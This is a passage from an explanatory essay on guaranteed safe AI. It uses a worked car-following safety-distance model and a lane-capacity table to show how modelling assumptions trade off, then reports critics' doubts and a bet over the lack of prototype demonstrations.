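The rule for following another car protects against the car in front braking suddenly. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$. The minimum safe distance is

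$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared. If the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8, the distance is

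$$15 + 0.4 + 124.0 - 56.3 \approx 83 \text{ metres}.$$

The distance depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. The last column of this table shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Front car's hardest braking | Rear car's guaranteed braking | Distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
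| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
| Stops instantly | 4 m/s² | 139 m | 750 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 42 m | 2,310 |

A busy motorway lane with human drivers can carry more than 2,000 cars an hour. The first set of assumptions would therefore greatly reduce the road's capacity, and allowing for an instant stop would reduce it by a further 39%. But if the designer can guarantee that the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the road regains the lost capacity without stronger assumptions about the driver in front.

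The assumptions can also be wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared when the rear car has left only 83 metres, the rear car could hit it at about 34 km/h. If the front car stops instantly because it has hit an overturned lorry, the impact could be at 76 km/h. These are the speeds if the rear car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. If it can brake at 8, it stops within 77 metres and avoids the collision in both cases, so a cautious assumption about one quantity can make up for a mistaken assumption about another.

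A driver may always do something outside these rules, so they do not refute the claim that no list of models is sure to contain the truth. But they show that a designer can narrow a model without understanding much about the people in it. Tyre grip limits how hard a driver can brake, so the designer does not need to know why the driver brakes. The resulting guarantee is useful, and people can check how often its assumptions fail by measuring how drivers behave.

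This is possible in driving because traffic law and custom define what counts as reasonable, and other drivers usually want to avoid a crash too. An attacker looking for the weakest point in a power grid has no such motive. A new kind of AI system may also act where there are no settled rules for assigning fault. A designer could still assume reasonable behaviour there, but with much less evidence.

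### A bet on a demonstration

Hatfield-Dodds has bet against the approach. In early 2025 he called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that sound models could be useful, but wrote that he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. ARIA's project descriptions do not yet include such a demonstration.

One participant thought "vaporware" was unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and its supporters had not promised major projects so soon. Another broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, but thought enough of the plan could be saved to be useful in areas such as software security. A co-author of the Bold Plan explanation said about two years later that the lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such plans more strongly to policymakers. He had hoped for a demonstration in a simple video game such as Super Mario. ARIA later invited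 proposals for small prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

A game would be a good test of whether the parts work together, but it would not show that the method works in an open environment, because a game's code already specifies everything that can happen in it. Another critic of the Bold Plan said a useful method should at least be able to prove a robot factory safe, and doubted that this one could. A factory's designers can control much of what happens inside, but its machines wear out, its suppliers make mistakes, and its robots eventually leave the building.
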